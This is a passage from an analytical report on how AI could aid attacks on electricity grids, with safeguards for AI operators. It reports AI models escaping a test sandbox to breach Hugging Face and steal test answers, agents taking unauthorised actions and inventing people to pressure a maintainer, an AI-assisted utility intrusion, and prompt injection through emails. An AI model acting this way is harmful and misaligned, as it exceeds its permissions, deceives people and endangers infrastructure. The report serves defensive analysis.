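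According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), the intruder had Claude gather information about the office network but did not explicitly ask it to look for control systems. Claude nevertheless found a server that connected the office to the utility's industrial equipment, recognised what it was and judged it a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had reached the equipment.

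Claude identified the server within hours after the intruder got into the office network, which Dragos says takes considerably longer by hand. The intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, so Claude supplied it. It also wrote a 17,000-line program for working inside the network and kept revising it as parts failed.

The known barrier between this intruder and the control platform was a login page that required a single password. That protection was weak, but it kept the intruder out, much as a changed administrator password saved some of the computers at the Polish wind and solar farms.

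Dragos concluded that the AI had used familiar techniques faster and had brought no new capability against industrial systems. It also wrote that it had not seen attackers use AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously. *AI Attacks on OT*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, attributes to CISA the similar view that the new tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics.

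Dragos' findings describe the models of January 2026, and models have improved a good deal since. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimated in February that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Eleven months at that rate is

2^(11 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5,

so the best models of December would handle tasks about five times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that two models released in the spring had already beaten the trend.

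OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an August entry in a database of AI incidents, makes a stronger claim about real attacks. It describes hackers using AI to write code that gave them unauthorised access to industrial control systems and control over them, causing harm or disruption. But that assessment is labelled "AI generated", so on its own it is weak evidence that anyone lost control of their equipment.

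In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice dated 5 December, the FBI reports that since at least October attackers have used AI agents against organisations in several infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The agents help with everything from scouting a target to stealing its data. The signs of attack the FBI lists concern web logins, cloud services and passwords, so they correspond to the early stages of the Ukrainian intrusions.

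The FBI adds that these attacks rapidly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. The attackers in Poland similarly combined a default password, an overlooked router port and a badly configured mobile network to get from a wind farm to a heat and power plant.

### What AI can do in simulated networks

AISI tests how far a model can get without human help by having it attack a simulated network, known as a cyber range. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest range in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median time was 15.4 hours, longer than the five hours in that title, and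 the median cost was $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

The models had to gain administrator control over the Windows computers in a fictional company's research department. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one. The 2015 intruders did something similar when they compromised the distributors' directory servers, but they still had much to do before they could operate the breakers.

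The conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A fault in the simulated router let the models reach protected inner servers without first taking over the outer ones.
- AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation.

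The absence of defenders would normally be the largest of these advantages. It is less unrealistic for a utility like the 2015 victims, though, because none of them monitored its control network as ICS-CERT recommended.

AISI also has a range that more closely resembles a power grid. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range, called Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026 AISI reported the first success on it, when a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was undefended and the model started with access to it. This appears to be the latest published result on the range, so nobody outside the institute knows how the models of autumn 2026 would do, though they would probably do at least as well.

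Ten attempts is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even taking 30% at face value, what it would mean on a real grid depends on how many tries an attacker gets. With five unnoticed tries at one company, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

With a single try at each of three companies, the chance of succeeding at all of them, as the intruders did in 2015, would be

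0.3³ = 2.7%.

Both figures hold only if the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when the same model makes them all. A failed attempt in a simulation has no consequences, but on a real network it may alert the staff.

### AI in the grid's own control rooms

Grid operators have begun to use generative AI in their control rooms, mostly to help staff interpret information. The California Independent System Operator, which balances supply and demand for about 80% of the state, is piloting a platform called Genie from the software company OATI, according to Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*. The pilot starts with outage management, which involves tracking equipment that is out of service.

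Other tools help operators handle alarms, which can arrive by the hundred when something goes wrong. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, offers one that answers plain-English questions about alarms and picks out the critical ones. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) presents a similar dashboard from a US national laboratory. GridMind, a research system at Argonne National Laboratory, goes further by running grid calculations and recommending actions, but its developers stress that it does not replace operators. HSI, a training company, advises utilities in *AI in the Control Room* to connect AI to live systems only in a read-only or advisory mode.

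None of these descriptions has the AI opening breakers by itself. Genie is the least clear case because OATI calls it "agentic", the industry's word for AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 panel discussion, warns that "a single wrong recommendation" could lead to an outage. The word "recommendation" suggests that a person still decides, but a vendor's wording is weak evidence of how a control room works.

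Software already switches grid equipment without human approval, both in protective relays and in the systems that isolate a damaged section of line and restore power to the rest. It follows rules that engineers wrote and can check in advance, but nobody could list beforehand everything a general-purpose AI model might do with the same authority.

An AI system that only advises operators can still do harm by distorting their view of the grid. An alarm tool could rank an urgent alarm at the bottom of the list, so that an operator might overlook a failing transformer, or it could report a nonexistent fault, which might lead an operator to disconnect a healthy line. Every technical check in the system would treat that disconnect command as legitimate because it came from the operator.

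An outsider might also turn such a tool against its owner. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer requests, and that an organisation's own AI may follow them. It recommends requiring a person's approval before any system that reads untrusted outside information can change settings. An outage-management tool would presumably have to read requests from other companies, so this advice applies to it.

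An AI given control of breakers would start with the valid login, the right software and the detailed knowledge of the network that the 2015 intruders spent more than six months acquiring. It would also leave few of the traces that might have exposed those intruders, because most of them were signs of someone gaining access, which the AI would already have as an authorised operator.

### AI that breaks in without being asked

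In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were taking a test of hacking ability, ExploitGym, in an environment with no direct internet access. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software there. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and took them from its production database.

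Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several login credentials. Security staff at Hugging Face and OpenAI both noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when OpenAI's team got in touch.

Later that month, AISI had a similar incident while running 122 attempts at a hacking challenge with several models, which it had given internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the attempts, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting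 it, but the maintainer refused.

All but one of the ten attempts involved Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts altogether, so it overstepped in

9 ÷ 43 = 21%

of them. That percentage is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere. The actions came mainly from one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them. In some runs a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI found no resulting harm and could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

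In both incidents the testers had told the models to hack something and weakened or removed their safeguards, but the models themselves chose the target and how far to go to finish the task. The behaviour has since appeared in simulations too. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

It is easier to imagine an AI harming a grid as a side effect of another task than causing a blackout on purpose, which neither incident gives any reason to expect. A model searching for passwords or data might pass through a utility's network, as the Polish attackers passed through a wind farm's, and probe whatever it found there. Such probing can make industrial devices fail. The 2015 intruders probably avoided it, but a model working on an unrelated task might be less careful. This is speculation, but it requires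 only the kind of persistence that the attackers showed in both incidents.

### Where the comparison with Ukraine holds

The Ukrainian attacks are relevant to AI mainly because they required so little new technology. In 2015, valid commands from the operators' own controls were enough to cut power. To do the same, an AI would need access and an understanding of the operators' software, but it would not need to invent a weapon against the grid.

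For this reason, Dragos' finding that AI brought no new industrial capability to Monterrey is less reassuring than it sounds. By the same standard, much of the 2015 attack was not new either. The finding is more reassuring about what comes after the break-in. The Ukrainian intruders developed an attack for particular equipment, very probably tested it, and carried it out at three companies in an hour. Claude did not start that work at Monterrey, so the intrusion provides little evidence about whether it could have done it. The best evidence that a model can do such work is the 3 successes in 10 attempts at Cooling Tower.

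The main costs of the 2015 attack seem to have been labour and local knowledge. The intruders spent months looking for passwords, learned three management systems and needed a team at the controls. AI can reduce these costs. It reads manuals quickly, and copies of one model can work at many screens at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, one run of the Zero Energy task for each of the three distributors would come to

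3 × $168 = $504.

That covers only the cost of running the model for one stage of an intrusion, in a network without defenders. Still, it suggests money would no longer be much of an obstacle at that stage.

AI might also remove the choice attackers faced in Ukraine between adapting and running unattended. The 2015 team could adapt but needed people at the controls throughout, while Industroyer ran unattended in 2016 but could not correct its own mistakes. An AI agent could in principle do both. Claude's repeated revisions of its own tools at Monterrey are a modest example, but nobody has publicly reported an agent doing this against a grid.

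### Where it is weaker

Like the 2015 attackers, an AI working through the utilities' remote controls could open breakers but could not stop crews from closing them by hand.

An AI adversary might attack more companies at once, since it can run many copies of itself. Opening breakers at ten utilities instead of three would not necessarily make the outage longer at any one of them, because each would have its own crews. Utilities that depend on borrowed crews would suffer more. Restoring remote control would also take longer, since all ten utilities might need the same replacement converters from the same manufacturer. In 2015, when only three companies were attacked, they operated under constraints for at least two months afterward.

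AI-driven intrusions also seem to be noisy so far. Claude tried passwords in bulk at Monterrey, and the FBI lists rapid bursts of traffic among the signs of these attacks. By contrast, the intruders at the Ukrainian distributors stayed for over half a year without anyone stopping them. A burst of traffic on a control network should stand out to anyone watching. An AI could presumably work slowly if told to, but it would lose some of its advantage in speed. Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control may well still apply in this form.

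The attackers also had the backing of Russia, which could pay a team for months and keep it out of reach of American courts. The 2015 intruders also seem to have had equipment to practise on, as the makers of Industroyer probably did. An AI can replace some of the programmers, but somebody still has to buy and connect equipment such as a remote terminal unit. Simulated substations, like those Salazar and colleagues used to study Industroyer2, could replace some of that hardware, though nobody has shown that they would be good enough for preparing a real attack.

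Attackers without state backing would at least not have to wait long for capable models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. If the shorter lag held for Cooling Tower, an open model would complete it between September and December 2026. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the spring's sudden improvement. If they do, no company will be able to switch them off the way OpenAI switched off the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

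### Safeguards when the operator is the adversary

Most of a utility's defences are meant to keep out unauthorised users. They do little against authorised operators, which would include an AI with authority over breakers.

| Safeguard | Against an intruder with a stolen password | Against an AI operator that misuses its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Useful | Useless, because the login is genuine |
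| Signed commands | Useful against commands from outside the control system | Useless, because the signature is genuine |
| Limited area for each control position | Useful if the positions have separate passwords | Useful if different systems hold the positions |
| Second approval from elsewhere | Useful if the intruder has not got there too | Useful if the approver is not a copy of the same model |
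| Company-wide limit on how fast breakers open | Useful | Useful if the AI cannot change the limit |
| Relay settings that staff can change only on site | Protects equipment, not supply | The same |
| Crews who can switch by hand | Restores supply | Restores supply |

Restricting each AI operator to one area limits the damage only if the operators fail separately. Suppose that 17 local dispatch centres each had an AI operator confined to its own three substations. A fault in one would affect 6% of the network. If all 17 ran the same model, however, a single flaw or hidden instruction could affect all of them, and so the whole network.

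The same problem affects second approvals. The July incident at AISI is enough to make a second copy of the same model a poor choice for checking an AI's commands, even though an AI checker would take no extra staff and cause little delay. In that incident, one agent offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left behind. Those agents were all trying to solve the same problem, so the incident doesn't show that a checker would collude with the system it is checking.

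A human approver is more independent. In AISI's case, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code despite pressure from several invented people, but AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow. A control room operator who approves hundreds of sensible commands a week may also stop reading them closely.

A limit on switching speed has the advantage that it does not depend on anybody's judgement. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. If a utility took as long to disconnect an AI operator, and its system allowed five breakers in any ten minutes, the AI could open about

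6 × 5 = 30

in that time. Of the 51 substations in the earlier example, with one essential breaker at each, 21 would still have power. Without a limit it could open all 51 in minutes. The limit has to sit in equipment that the AI cannot reconfigure, and operators need a way around it in an emergency, which the AI must not be able to use.

A data diode is a better safeguard than a read-only setting for an AI that only advises, as it is for people who only need to see measurements. The diode does not protect operators from bad advice, so they also need a way to check the advice, such as the original alarm list on a separate screen.

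The utility also has to be able to disconnect the AI and keep operating. If it relies on the AI for switching, it could lose remote control when it disconnects the AI and have to depend on its crews. One distributor lost remote control in 2015 when it shut down its SCADA system. ICS-CERT's advice to plan for manual operation, assuming the control system is working against you, applies unchanged to an AI operator.

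That safeguard may weaken as AI becomes more useful. OATI presents AI as a way to help operators who often have less institutional experience than their predecessors. A utility that uses AI to make up for lost experience will find it harder to work without AI when it has to, unless it keeps sending staff to substations to practise.
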